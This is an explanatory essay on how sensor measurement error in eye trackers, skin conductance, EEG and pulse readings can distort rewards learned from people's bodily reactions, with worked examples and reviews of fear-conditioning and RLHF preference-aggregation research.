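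Suppose Ruth is wearing an EEG cap while she compares two answers from a language model, A on the left and B on the right, with a line between them. While reading A, 2 cm to the left of the line, she notices a false claim. The decoder correctly detects her reaction, and the system turns it into a reward of −0.8 for whichever answer she was looking at. But her webcam eye tracker has an offset of 3° to the right, so it records her gaze 1.1 cm to the right of the line. B gets the −0.8 and A gets no penalty, so a stronger reaction to the mistake in A would make the system favour A more.

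Over many looks, the effect depends on whether the error is an offset or noise. Suppose answers A and B are each 12 cm wide, and Ruth notices ten mistakes in A and six in B, spread evenly across each answer. The system assigns every look left of the line between them to A and every look right of it to B.

| Tracking error | Mistakes assigned to A | Mistakes assigned to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
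| Offset of 3° to the right | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Sideways noise with a standard deviation of 3° | 9.6 | 6.4 |

The offset moves about a quarter of A's mistakes to B and none the other way, so the worse answer appears better. Noise moves about a tenth of the mistakes in each direction, which narrows the difference but keeps the order. A pull towards the centre would not move a look across the line on its own, but it would bring the look closer, so noise could more easily push it across. If the answers swapped sides at random over many comparisons, the offset would narrow the average difference, as noise does, instead of reversing it.

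The robot and language-model experiments did not assign rewards in this way, so nobody knows how common the problem would be. But researchers faced the same difficulty in an eye-contact experiment described by Niehorster and colleagues, in which people sat about 1.5 metres apart. The wearable trackers had offsets of 1.73° to 3.37°, while a person's eyes and mouth were less than 3° apart at that distance. The trackers could therefore have recorded a look at the eyes as a look at the mouth, so the researchers recorded only whether someone looked at the face.

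## Accurate readings that mean different things in different bodies

An eye tracker that always located a person's gaze correctly would still not show how they felt about what they were looking at. Sensors measure bodily responses, which can differ between two people who have the same feeling. A more accurate sensor cannot remove that difference.

### Gain in the body

Suppose the robot arm's near miss raises Ruth's and Owen's alarm by the same 4 points. Ruth's skin conductance rises by 0.10 microsiemens per point and Owen's by 0.02, so a perfect sensor records a rise of 0.40 for her and 0.08 for him. A decoder that reports alarm only when conductance rises by 0.20 or more would miss Owen's alarm.

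The gain that matters here has two parts:

change in reading = sensor gain × body gain × change in feeling

For Owen this is 1 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. A faulty sensor with a gain of one fifth would give the same result on Ruth (0.2 × 0.10 × 4 = 0.08). A technician can find the faulty sensor by connecting it to a resistor of known value, but no such standard exists for alarm, so nobody can check Owen's 0.02 in the same way.

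As with low sensor gain, averaging more readings or subtracting his calm level would not help.

### People whose skin barely responds

Researchers distinguish a person's skin conductance level, which drifts over minutes, from a skin conductance response, a brief rise after an event. Much of the evidence on who responds comes from fear conditioning experiments, in which a volunteer sees two shapes, one often followed by something unpleasant, such as a mild electric shock. Someone who has learned the connection should sweat more when they see that shape.

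*Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* (Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 fear-conditioning papers from a six-month period. Sixteen had rules for excluding "non-responders", who made up 0 to 14% of participants. Eleven excluded "non-learners", people whose skin did not react sufficiently more to the dangerous shape than to the safe one. Each of the eleven defined non-learners differently, and they excluded from 2% to 74% of participants, though the highest figure includes some non-responders.

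Many of these people had probably learned which shape was dangerous. In one of the team's own datasets, 32 people had skin responses that were no larger for the dangerous shape than for the safe one, but as a group they still rated the dangerous shape as clearly more frightening. Their skin conductance readings could be accurate and still be misleading about their fear.

Even people who respond don't respond every time. In the same dataset, the skin showed no measurable response to 10% of the unpleasant events and 38% of the shapes that warned of them. A robot's near miss is probably more like the warning, since nothing touches the viewer.

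Participant losses can be larger in other kinds of experiment. *The regulatory effect of choice in Situation Selection*, which used pleasant and unpleasant pictures, excluded 14 people as non-responders and kept 51.

### Differences between racial groups

In *Assessment of skin conductance in African American and Non–African American participants*, Kredlow and colleagues (2017) combined five fear-conditioning samples from four laboratories. They excluded people who had no measurable skin conductance level or no measurable response even to the unpleasant event, which removed 24.3% of African American participants and 14.3% of the others.

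The exclusion rate for African American participants ranged from 0 to 48.3% across the samples. A fixed property of skin is unlikely to explain such a wide range on its own, so equipment, procedure and small samples probably contributed. The paper reports a gap in exclusions with an effect size of 0.54, usually considered medium, but the pooled percentages convert to about 0.36. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the samples are combined.

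A later study, *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress* (Grey, Davis and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. The researchers gave 301 young adults arithmetic problems in a brain scanner and made discouraging comments to raise their stress. Skin conductance data were unusable for 55 of the 201 Black participants (27%) and 15 of the 100 White participants (15%). Equipment failure caused seven of these 70 losses, and the rest were excluded because the signal was too weak compared with the noise. Excluding data on that basis cannot distinguish a person who sweats little from an electrode that records badly.

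The exclusions lowered the Black share of the sample only slightly, from 67% to 63%, but a decoder trained on the remaining data would have few examples of people of any race whose skin responds weakly.

Among people with usable data, the racial difference in skin conductance may be more in the resting level than in the size of responses. *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone* (Harnett, Fani and colleagues, 2023) tested people about two weeks after a traumatic event such as a car crash, using shapes and a blast of air to the throat. Black participants had a lower resting level than White participants, by 0.69 standard deviations, but the two groups' responses to the shapes did not differ significantly. If the difference is only in the resting level, subtracting each person's resting level would remove it. However, the comparison covers only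 133 of the study's 283 participants, and *Negative life experiences contribute to racial differences in the neural response* (2019) did find racial differences in skin conductance responses to threat.

Group differences can also depend on sex and place. *Ethnic Differences in Physiological Responses to Fear Conditioned Stimuli* (Martínez, Franco-Chaves et al., 2014) compared 39 Puerto Rican people in San Juan with 39 White people in Boston. The Puerto Rican men responded more strongly than the Boston men, but the women in the two cities did not differ. If a developer assigned one gain to each ethnic group, it would be wrong for many of the group's members.

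### Possible causes

Some explanations for the racial differences concern the skin. Bradford, DeFalco and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Signals Are Being Amplified?*, list the number of active sweat glands, the thickness of the skin's outer layer, the salts in sweat, and the skin's temperature and electrical resistance. They conclude that nobody has clearly shown that such traits explain the differences. Much of the research is decades old and classified people by race without considering how individuals' skin varied.

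Other explanations concern people's life experiences. In the 2019 study, skin conductance responses varied with exposure to violence, family income and neighbourhood disadvantage. When the researchers accounted for these factors, the racial differences in brain activity shrank.

Harnett and colleagues tested whether similar disadvantages explained the lower resting level in their study. They found no significant evidence that education, employment, marital status, income, earlier trauma or neighbourhood deprivation accounted for it. None of these factors directly measures discrimination, so discrimination remains a possible cause. The paper's title attributes differences in "neurophysiological tone" to structural inequities, but its analysis supports this for the startle reflex and not for skin conductance.

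The laboratory may also affect people differently. In *Pre-Learning Stress That Is Temporally Removed from Acquisition Impairs Fear Learning*, people who had reacted to an earlier stressor showed smaller skin responses to the danger signal than people who had not been exposed to the stressor. Someone who distrusts researchers or finds the visit stressful might have a smaller response for the same reason. This could contribute to a racial gap, but that is speculative.

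Excluding non-responders can make the remaining groups look more alike, as removing outliers can in smartwatch studies. This may be one reason studies disagree about the size of responses but agree more about who gets excluded.

Whether to correct the readings depends on the cause. If Owen has few active sweat glands, he may be as alarmed as Ruth, and increasing his readings would be right. If experience has made him less easily alarmed, his small response is accurate, and increasing it would add alarm he does not feel. A drug that activates sweat glands directly, without any emotion, could help separate these explanations. If Owen's readings were still lower than Ruth's under the drug, that would suggest a difference in their skin or glands.

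### Medicines, age and neurological differences

Beta blockers, which reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, should have little direct effect on skin conductance, because the nerves that control sweating mainly use a different chemical, acetylcholine. Anticholinergic medicines, which doctors prescribe for conditions such as an overactive bladder, block acetylcholine and can reduce sweating, and some also speed up the heart. If a person takes one that does both, a decoder that uses skin conductance could classify them as calm while one that uses the pulse classifies them as agitated.

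Grey and colleagues excluded people taking beta blockers, stimulants, antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or a common class of antidepressants. This makes sense in a study of how the brain responds to stress. But if developers trained a decoder on data from such a study, the data would include no one on these medicines, even though many people who take them would later use the system.

Age seems to explain little of the variation in skin conductance. In *Demographic factors predict magnitude of conditioned fear*, Rosenbaum, Bui and colleagues (2015) tested 222 people as they learned to fear a signal, and found that age, gender and education together predicted a small but significant part of the variation. Correcting for these traits would leave most of the differences between individuals uncorrected.

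The rule for counting responses can also disadvantage some people. Researchers often count a rise only if it exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.05 microsiemens. People with a low skin conductance level tend to have smaller responses, so a fixed threshold can "preferentially exclude" them, as Kleckner, Wormwood and colleagues (2023) warn. An earlier version of their work, *Adaptive thresholding increases ability to detect changes* (2021), proposes setting the threshold as a percentage of the person's current level and finds that 1.9% works best. That is 0.019 microsiemens for someone at 1 microsiemens and 0.19 for someone at 10.

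The team developed the rule with 254 young adults and then tried it on 20 autistic children. It distinguished more arousing tasks from less arousing ones better than the fixed threshold did. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects how well researchers can read autistic children's responses. Whether autism changes the relationship between feeling and sweating remains unclear from this study, because the second group included no non-autistic children for comparison.

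Parkinson's disease can reduce movement of the facial muscles, so a person may feel amused or annoyed while their face hardly changes. A camera would record the still face correctly, but a system that used facial reactions as a reward, as in the taxi experiment by Cui and colleagues, could mistake this person for someone who did not care what happened.

### From a larger response to a stronger preference

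Using the size of a bodily response as a reward depends on an inference: if Ruth's body responds more than Owen's, she has the stronger preference about what the robot did. This requires four premises:

1. The robot's action caused the response.
2. The response grows with the strength of the feeling, at the same rate in both people.
3. The feeling is of the kind the decoder assumes, such as alarm rather than delight.
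4. The feeling reflects what the person wants the robot to do.

Concentration can produce a bodily response unrelated to liking or disliking an action. In *Perceived mental effort correlates with changes in tonic arousal during attentional tasks*, people had more skin conductance responses during three attention tasks than while resting with their eyes open. A viewer who found the robot hard to follow might therefore seem to have strong feelings about it.

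The size of a response is also a weak guide to the strength of a feeling. Harnett and colleagues found that skin responses to the dangerous shape were larger on average, but only by 0.23 standard deviations of the difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 41% of people responded more to the safe shape, and a decoder that chose the shape with the larger response would be wrong for them. Some of them may not have learned which shape was dangerous, and noise may have reversed the order for others.

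More fearful people can even show a smaller difference in skin response. Among 268 people whose data Lonsdorf and colleagues reanalysed, those who responded more to the safe shape averaged 40.5 on an anxiety questionnaire, compared with 36.6 for those with the largest difference in the expected direction. This may be because anxious people also react to safe things.

#### A person taking a beta blocker

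Suppose Ruth's heart rate rises by 20 beats per minute at the near miss. Owen is equally alarmed, but he takes a beta blocker, and his heart rate rises by 5. A system that adds up these increases would count her alarm as four times as strong as his.

Comparisons among Owen's readings on the medicine could still be useful. If the calm pass raises his heart rate by 1 beat and the near miss by 5, the order is right. The inference fails when the system compares his 5 with her 20, or with his own readings from before he started the medicine.

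Owen's lower pulse may partly reflect less alarm. Some people take beta blockers before performing on stage because a steadier heart helps them feel calmer. The drug could therefore reduce both Owen's alarm and his body's response to any alarm that remains, and how much it has reduced each can't be determined from his pulse alone.

#### Fear and delight

*Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia* reports how much people's skin conductance level rose above its resting value while they watched different film clips:

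| Film clip | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Happy | 0.64 |
| Threatening | 0.61 |
| Sad | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.59 |

These results don't usefully distinguish a happy clip from a threatening one. The neutral clip raised the level almost as much as the others, so most of the rise may have come from watching a film. But the table shows average levels, and brief responses could contain more information. Totsukawa's *Decoding Emotions Through Skin Signals* describes a study of 33 people that compared how these responses develop over time in videos evoking fear, family bonding and funniness. A decoder could use such differences to identify the emotion only if they were consistent from person to person.

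People may also like something without showing much bodily response. While preparing the experiment in *Utilizing rewards to dampen fear and its recovery*, researchers tried several kinds of reward on men, and only erotic pictures of women produced stable skin conductance responses. If we used skin conductance to measure how much the men wanted each reward, the other rewards would appear to have little value to them.

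#### Someone trained to stay calm

An experienced pilot watches a simulated aircraft approach the runway too fast. Her pulse and skin hardly change, because she has practised this situation many times. She may still want the aircraft to slow down more than any other viewer does. Her training may have made her less afraid or better at controlling her reaction, but neither would weaken her preference for a safe landing.

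Whether a person chose to face something unpleasant can also change their response. In *The regulatory effect of choice in Situation Selection*, people saw some unpleasant pictures by choice and others because the researchers imposed them. When people had chosen, their skin conductance rose more in the first second but fell more in the last. The overall average did not differ significantly between chosen and imposed pictures. The same person could therefore seem more or less upset depending on which second a decoder used.

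The reverse can happen too, when arousal rises but opinions stay the same. In *State anxiety by itself does not change political attitudes*, the threat of an electric shock raised skin conductance but did not change people's political views. A bodily response can show that something has affected a person, but not what she wants.

When one person watches similar events on the same day, a larger response to one of them is some evidence that it caused more arousal. Inferring a preference requires separate evidence of whether the person welcomed the arousal, and comparing arousal between people requires knowing how much each person's signal changes for a given change in arousal.

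### Putting everyone on the same scale

The usual remedy is to rescale each person's readings to run from 0 to 1, as McDuff and Kapoor did with the pulse:

scaled reading = (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This removes differences in offset and gain, so Owen's rise of 0.08 and Ruth's of 0.40 in the first example both become 1. That is the right result if they were equally alarmed.

But the formula also divides by the range of the person's feelings. Suppose Mei has the same gain as Ruth but hardly cares about the near miss, so her alarm rises by only 0.8 points. Her reading rises by 0.08, the same as Owen's, and rescaling turns it into 1 as well. The three viewers now appear equally alarmed, although Mei's alarm rose only a fifth as much as the others'.

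This can change what a robot learns. The table shows three viewers' discomfort readings for a fast and a slow pass of the arm, with the rescaled values in brackets.

| | Fast pass | Slow pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 (1) | 2 (0) |
| Owen | 1 (0) | 3 (1) |
| Mei | 1 (0) | 3 (1) |
| Total | 10 (1) | 8 (2) |

If training minimises total discomfort, it selects the slow pass when it uses the original readings and the fast pass when it uses the rescaled ones. With only two options, rescaling turns the total into a majority vote, so mild annoyance counts as much as terror.

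Which result is better depends on why Ruth's readings are so high. If the arm passes close to her face and she really feels that much discomfort, the robot should probably use the slow pass. If her body instead responds four times as strongly as the others' to the same discomfort, her true discomfort is 2 for the fast pass and 0.5 for the slow one. The totals are then 4 and 6.5, so the fast pass is better. Both explanations produce the same recordings, so nobody can determine from the recordings alone which one is correct.

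Developers might still give everyone an equal vote, as elections do. That may be fair, but they would be deciding how much each person's feelings should count, not correcting a measurement error.

Rescaling also depends on what happened during the recording. If Owen never saw a near miss, the most annoying thing he saw would get a 1, however trivial. If Ruth sneezed and her reading jumped to 20, her reading for the near miss would be rescaled to a fraction of 1.

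Adjusting for differences in response size lets researchers keep more people. When Lonsdorf and colleagues applied their strictest rule for non-learners to the original readings, it excluded 76.7% of one sample. After they took logarithms of the readings and divided each person's responses by that person's largest one, the same rule still excluded 52.6%, so differences in response size were only part of the problem.

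Bradford and colleagues warn that statistical adjustments for biased equipment may also remove meaningful differences between groups. Grey and colleagues standardised their skin conductance recordings before estimating people's responses. They report racial differences in stress ratings, heart rate and brain activity, but their summary lists none in skin conductance. Standardising may have removed a difference, or there may have been none.

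To tell whether Ruth cares more or just sweats more, developers would need evidence outside the recording, such as how long she would wait for the slow pass.

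## How measurement error changes each person's influence on a reward

A developer who cannot tell whether Ruth cares more than Owen may average their readings into one reward. A fault in Owen's sensor can then change how much he counts, and sometimes how much Ruth counts too.

### Influence in an average

Take the reward for an option, such as the robot arm's slow pass, to be the average reading of everyone who watched it. As before, each reading follows this model:

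reading = offset + gain × true reaction + noise

If everyone watches both option X and option Y, then

reward for X − reward for Y = average of [gain × (true reaction to X − true reaction to Y)] + average difference in noise

Each person's offset is the same for both options, so it cancels. The noise shrinks towards zero as readings accumulate. This leaves each person's preference multiplied by their gain, so a person's influence is their gain divided by the number of people. The unsourced results below are deductions from this model, and nobody has measured them in a working system.

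The table shows how much the average of Ruth's and Owen's alarm readings falls when Owen's true reaction to the near miss falls by 4 points.

| Fault in Owen's reading | Fall in the average |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Constant offset | 2 |
| Noise | 2, over many readings |
| Gain of one half | 1 |
| No usable recording | 0 |
| He is thrilled, and the system treats it as alarm | 2, but in the wrong direction |

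Losing Owen's recording also doubles Ruth's influence, because the average now consists only of her readings. In a group of 100, losing 30 people raises the influence of each of the other 70 by 43%.

Low gain can overturn a majority even when the sensor has no noise. Suppose 60 people prefer Y by one point and 40 prefer X by one point, but the sensor has a gain of one half for the 60. The measured preference for Y totals 30 points and the preference for X totals 40, so X wins. Putcha and colleagues found in pigs that pigment can reduce gain in a real device.

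Excluding people can change the result even when the rule for excluding them looks neutral. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show this for stated opinions in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They analysed a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The paper leaves open whether the filtered scores would train a better model. A filter for signal quality could also change the result, as in the earlier example based on the San Diego sample.

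### Noise after a yes-or-no decoder

Many decoders convert each person's reading into a label, such as "prefers X" or "prefers Y", and noise in the reading then reduces that person's influence, even if the noise averages to zero. If the readings are averaged directly, such noise does not reduce anyone's influence.

Suppose 60 people prefer Y and 40 prefer X. The decoder is right 55% of the time for people who prefer Y and 72% for those who prefer X, perhaps because their hair lets the electrodes make better contact. Each decoded preference counts as one vote.

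| | People who prefer Y | People who prefer X |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 | 40 |
| Decoder accuracy | 55% | 72% |
| Expected votes for what they want | 33.0 | 28.8 |
| Expected votes for the other option | 27.0 | 11.2 |
| Net votes for what they want | 6.0 | 17.6 |

X gets 55.8 votes on average and Y gets 44.2, so X, the minority's choice, usually wins. If the decoder produces one output per person, X wins about 87% of the time.

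If the decoder is right with probability p, a person's vote goes to their own choice with probability p and to the other option with probability 1 − p. Their average net vote is therefore p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.10 at 55% accuracy and 0.44 at 72%. At 50% the vote has no weight, and below 50% it counts against the person's own choice, which could happen if the decoder usually mistook delight for alarm.

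*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a more general version for any yes-or-no label:

average label = false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × truth

Here truth is 1 or 0, and the hit rate is how often the label is "yes" when the truth is "yes". The formula has the same form as the model of a sensor reading, with the false-alarm rate as the offset and the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as the gain. A yes-or-no decoder therefore turns noise in a signal into low gain in the label.

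#### When the minority wins

With 60 people against 40, the minority wins on average if each of its votes keeps more than 1.5 times as much weight as each majority vote. If the decoder reads the majority with 55% accuracy, 57.5% accuracy for the minority is enough for a tie on average. If its accuracy for the majority is above about 83%, the majority wins on average even when the decoder reads the minority perfectly. Small differences in accuracy therefore matter most when the decoder is only slightly better than guessing.

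Accuracy differs enough between some real decoders to overturn a 60–40 majority, but not between others. In the Bremen experiment with a simulated robot arm, the worst and best decoders (84% and 99% accurate) would have given weights of 0.68 and 0.98, a ratio of 1.44, just below the 1.5 needed. In San Diego, the fNIRS decoder performed at chance in the poor sessions, so votes from those sessions would have had no weight.

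Some stated preferences may be about as noisy as decoded bodily signals. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from small to nearly 50%. A decoder that is wrong 45% of the time would be within that range. Such estimates are uncertain because there is no definitive record of people's true preferences to check the labels against.

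Collecting more votes makes the wrong result more certain. If each of the 100 people watched the two options a thousand times and every verdict counted as a vote, X would still receive about 55.8% of the votes, and Y would almost never win. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* reaches a similar conclusion about how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Neither a larger sample nor a majority vote generally removes the bias that noisy labels cause.

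However, the order of the steps matters. If the system first combined about 90 verdicts from each person into one decision about what that person wants, and then counted each person once, accuracy for the majority would rise to roughly 83% and Y would tie. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't if an electrode is loose.

#### Averages and votes fail differently

Noise has little effect on an average of readings, but gain errors can distort it. If the reward is a count of verdicts, noise matters more, and low gain alone does no harm because halving both of a person's readings does not change which one is larger.

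Owen's sensor in the first example is noisy, so a single near miss reads higher than a single calm pass about 76% of the time. Averaging many readings would give him as much influence as Ruth. If the system instead turned each pair of readings into a vote, his votes would keep only 52% of their weight.

Real sensors often have both low gain and noise. If reactions are averaged, a person's weight equals the sensor's gain for them. If reactions are counted as votes, the weight depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise, so low gain makes the same noise matter more. Weak reactions lose more influence than strong ones, so a poorly measured person may still count when terrified but hardly at all when mildly annoyed.

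### Offsets and who watches what

An offset cancels only if the same mix of people judges both options. Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes through a building, and nobody feels anything about either. The sensors read 0.5 too high for people in group B and correctly for people in group A. If 20% of the people along the first route are in group B, the route scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If 80% of the people along the second route are in group B, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The robot learns to take the second route only because more of the people along it are in group B.

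The false difference of 0.30 could also hide a real one. If people in both groups liked the first route better by 0.20, the second would still score 0.10 higher. Taking more readings would not remove the offset. If both routes had the same share of group B, the offset would raise both scores equally and leave the comparison unchanged.

This could easily happen outside a laboratory. Different groups may use a building at different times, and a system that already tailors what it shows will show them different options. Even one person's offset may not cancel if it changes between recordings, as when an eye tracker becomes less accurate over a session.

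Yes-or-no decoders have the same problem. Suppose the decoder reports alarm in group A for 40% of alarming events and 10% of harmless ones, and in group B for 70% and 40%. The gap is 30 points in both groups, so their votes have equal weight when everyone sees the same events. But an event seen mainly by group B will collect more reports of alarm than if group A had mainly seen it, whether or not it is alarming.

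Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw a similar distinction for people who rate AI answers under stress. If the effects of stress vary randomly from person to person and centre on zero, they average out as the data grow. If working conditions push many raters in the same direction for a long time, averaging does not remove the shift. They propose this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and do not show that such a shift has happened.

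They also point out that errors shared between raters make a large sample less informative. By the standard formula, if the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of just 0.05, their average rating is about as precise as that of 17 independent raters. Bodily sensors could share errors if a hot room made a whole audience sweat while it watched one of the options.

### Four premises behind a biased policy

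The claim that sensor bias could distort what an AI system learns to do has four premises:

1. Sensor error differs between groups.
2. The difference survives the decoder.
3. The groups want different things.
4. The learner pools people into one reward.

If all four hold, the policy can favour the people whom the sensors read well by more than their numbers justify.

#### Does sensor error differ between groups?

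Evidence of sensor bias is strong for pulse oximeters, fairly strong for lost fNIRS recordings over hair, and mixed for heart rate measured at the wrist. It is indirect for error-related potentials, which several of the robot experiments used. Ordinary EEG caps fit coiled hair badly, but nobody seems to have compared how well error decoders work on people with different hair.

Stated preferences may have less of this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent they were. If that holds more widely, replacing ratings with bodily signals could introduce a link between a person's group and their measurement error that the ratings didn't have.

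#### Does the difference survive the decoder?

Subtracting the reading taken when a person is calm, or rescaling their signal, can remove some differences between people, but neither recovers information lost to noise or filtering.

Kim, Shin and Lee found in their experiment that robots generally earned more when the decoder was more accurate for the person whose EEG they used. They suggest that the differences between individuals may come from signal quality, the strength of each person's error response or how engaged they were. Of these, only poor signal quality would clearly be a fault of the sensor.

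*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that when label error differs between groups, requiring a classifier to pass a common fairness check can make matters worse. In one example, two groups have identical data. Group A's labels are all correct, but 70% of the true negatives in group B are labeled positive. A classifier trained on group A alone would be perfect. The best classifier that appears, on these labels, to find the same share of positives in both groups finds only half of the positives in group A.

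In another of their examples, a quarter of group B's labels are wrong. The classifier seems to find half of the positives in each group, but it actually finds two thirds of them in group B. A developer who compared a decoder's accuracy between groups could make the same mistake if the labels were less reliable for one group. These examples concern classifiers, which decide each case separately, whereas a policy that learns from a pooled reward affects everybody at once.

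#### Do the groups want different things?

Suppose all 100 people in the example with groups of 60 and 40 want the robot to avoid the same crash, and the decoder has the same accuracies as before. The safe option then gets 6.0 + 17.6 = 23.6 more votes than the crash. This margin is smaller than the 100 votes that perfect decoding would give, but it still favours the right option.

Unequal error makes learning less efficient. To pick the safe option 99% of the time, the system would need about 92 randomly chosen verdicts from this group, compared with about 23 if the decoder were right 72% of the time for everyone.

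Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a related result for language models. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, tunes a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. For a version that corrects for random flips in the choices, their limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one is proportional to

1 / (1 − 2 × flip rate) × √(1 / number of choices)

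If the decoder is right with probability p, the flip rate is 1 − p and the denominator of the first fraction is 2p − 1, which is also the weight of a vote. A 45% flip rate makes the limit ten times as large as it is with perfect labels, so the method would need 100 times as much data to compensate. A 28% flip rate would require about five times as much.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls a method of combining preferences "unanimous" if it chooses what everyone wants whenever everyone agrees. Counting decoded votes passes this test on average if decoding is more than 50% accurate for every group.

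The test can fail if the robot's reward also includes something other than people's reactions. Suppose the arm's fast pass alarms everyone and its slow pass alarms nobody. The reward is −1 for each verdict of "alarm", plus a bonus of 0.3 for speed. With a perfect decoder, the fast pass scores −0.7 and the slow pass scores 0. With the decoder above, 61.8% of verdicts on the fast pass are "alarm", so it scores −0.618 + 0.3 = −0.318. The slow pass gets no bonus and scores −0.382, because 38.2% of its verdicts are false alarms. The robot therefore learns the fast pass, even though everyone wants the slow one.

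Noise in the sensor has reduced how much a person's alarm affects the reward, while speed still counts as much as before. This may be a more immediate risk than one group's reactions outweighing another's, because many of the robot experiments combine a bodily signal with a task reward. Tuning the bonus better could fix it.

Very noisy feedback might also stop a system from learning at all. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) warns that training could diverge, never settling on a stable policy, when the decoder's error rate is relatively high.

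When people disagree, sensor error affects the goal only if it is related to what they want. If the decoder were equally poor for supporters of X and of Y, all the votes would shrink by the same factor and the majority would still win on average. There is some evidence that groups give AI systems different feedback. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the demographic make-up of the raters changed how a trained language model behaved. For robots, nobody has shown that preferences differ between the same groups as sensor error does. Age would be a sensible place to look, because fNIRS worked much better on people over 50 than on people under 30 in San Diego. If older people also preferred slower robots, a robot trained on everyone's fNIRS signals would probably be too slow for the average user.

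#### Does the learner pool people?

This premise does not hold for most of the EEG experiments, because they trained a separate robot for each person. Kim, for example, gave each of 12 people their own decoder and ran the training five times per person. Feedback sped up learning for nearly all 12, including some whose decoders were only moderately accurate.

Developers usually train language models using one reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices, generally without data on who made each choice. If they used bodily signals in the same way, the fourth premise would hold. It would also hold for a robot in a public place that learned from everyone who passed by.

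### Research on people who disagree

Several groups have analysed what happens when developers pool the choices of honest raters who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe this as a problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

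Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant, even though 80% of the choices are against mentioning it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, averaged over all the alternatives. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. They also prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from such choices alone, however many there are. If people gave numerical scores instead, averaging the scores would recover it.

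The quality of a person's sensor signal would be another kind of hidden context, because it affects the decoded choice but the reward model does not normally receive it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that noise does not change the ranking when it is independent and has the same distribution for every option. That result does not apply to the 60–40 example, because the noise there is correlated with what people want.

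Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which noise alone changes the winner. There are equal numbers of two types of people, who value three responses as follows:

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average, but pooled training ranks Response 1 first if people choose according to the usual formula, in which larger differences make the choice more predictable. When Shirali and colleagues made everyone's choices noisier by halving the differences in the formula, Response 2 came first.

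Applying their formula to one type at a time shows how a sensor that is noisier for one type might favour the other. If only type A's choices become noisier, type B's favourite, Response 2, wins. If only type B's choices become noisier, type A's favourite, Response 1, wins.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the minimum gap between a single reward and what a group wants grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. They also demonstrate the effect with a small language model. Most of the feedback favoured positive film reviews, and a minority favoured short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. Their alternative, maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off, requires good estimates of what each group wants.

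In these studies, a group loses influence because it is small or because its members' strong feelings count no more than other people's weak ones. Sensor error can also reduce a large group's influence. In the 60–40 example, the people who prefer Y cast 60% of the votes but have about 25% of the total weight (6.0 out of 23.6).

Researchers still debate how bad pooling can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They compare the average benefit from a model trained for this user with the best average any model could achieve. In the worst case, RLHF falls short by a very large factor if training must also keep the model close to its starting point. A worst case need not be typical, though. A later paper co-written by Haghtalab, cited in *Groupwise Distortion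 Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title.

Gölz and colleagues also show that randomness in choices can be useful, because repeated choices reveal how much each person cares. Someone who slightly prefers X will sometimes choose Y, while someone who strongly prefers X almost never will. Sensor noise could provide the same information, but only if developers know how noisy each person's sensor is, because otherwise they can't tell a weak preference from a weak signal.

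### Research on unreliable raters

Other research makes the opposite assumption, that everyone wants the same thing but some people report it badly. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) models teachers who share one reward but differ in how consistently they choose, and leaves differences in taste to future work. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that assuming people are more consistent than they are is particularly harmful. A developer who ignored decoder error would make that mistake about the people whose signals are worst.

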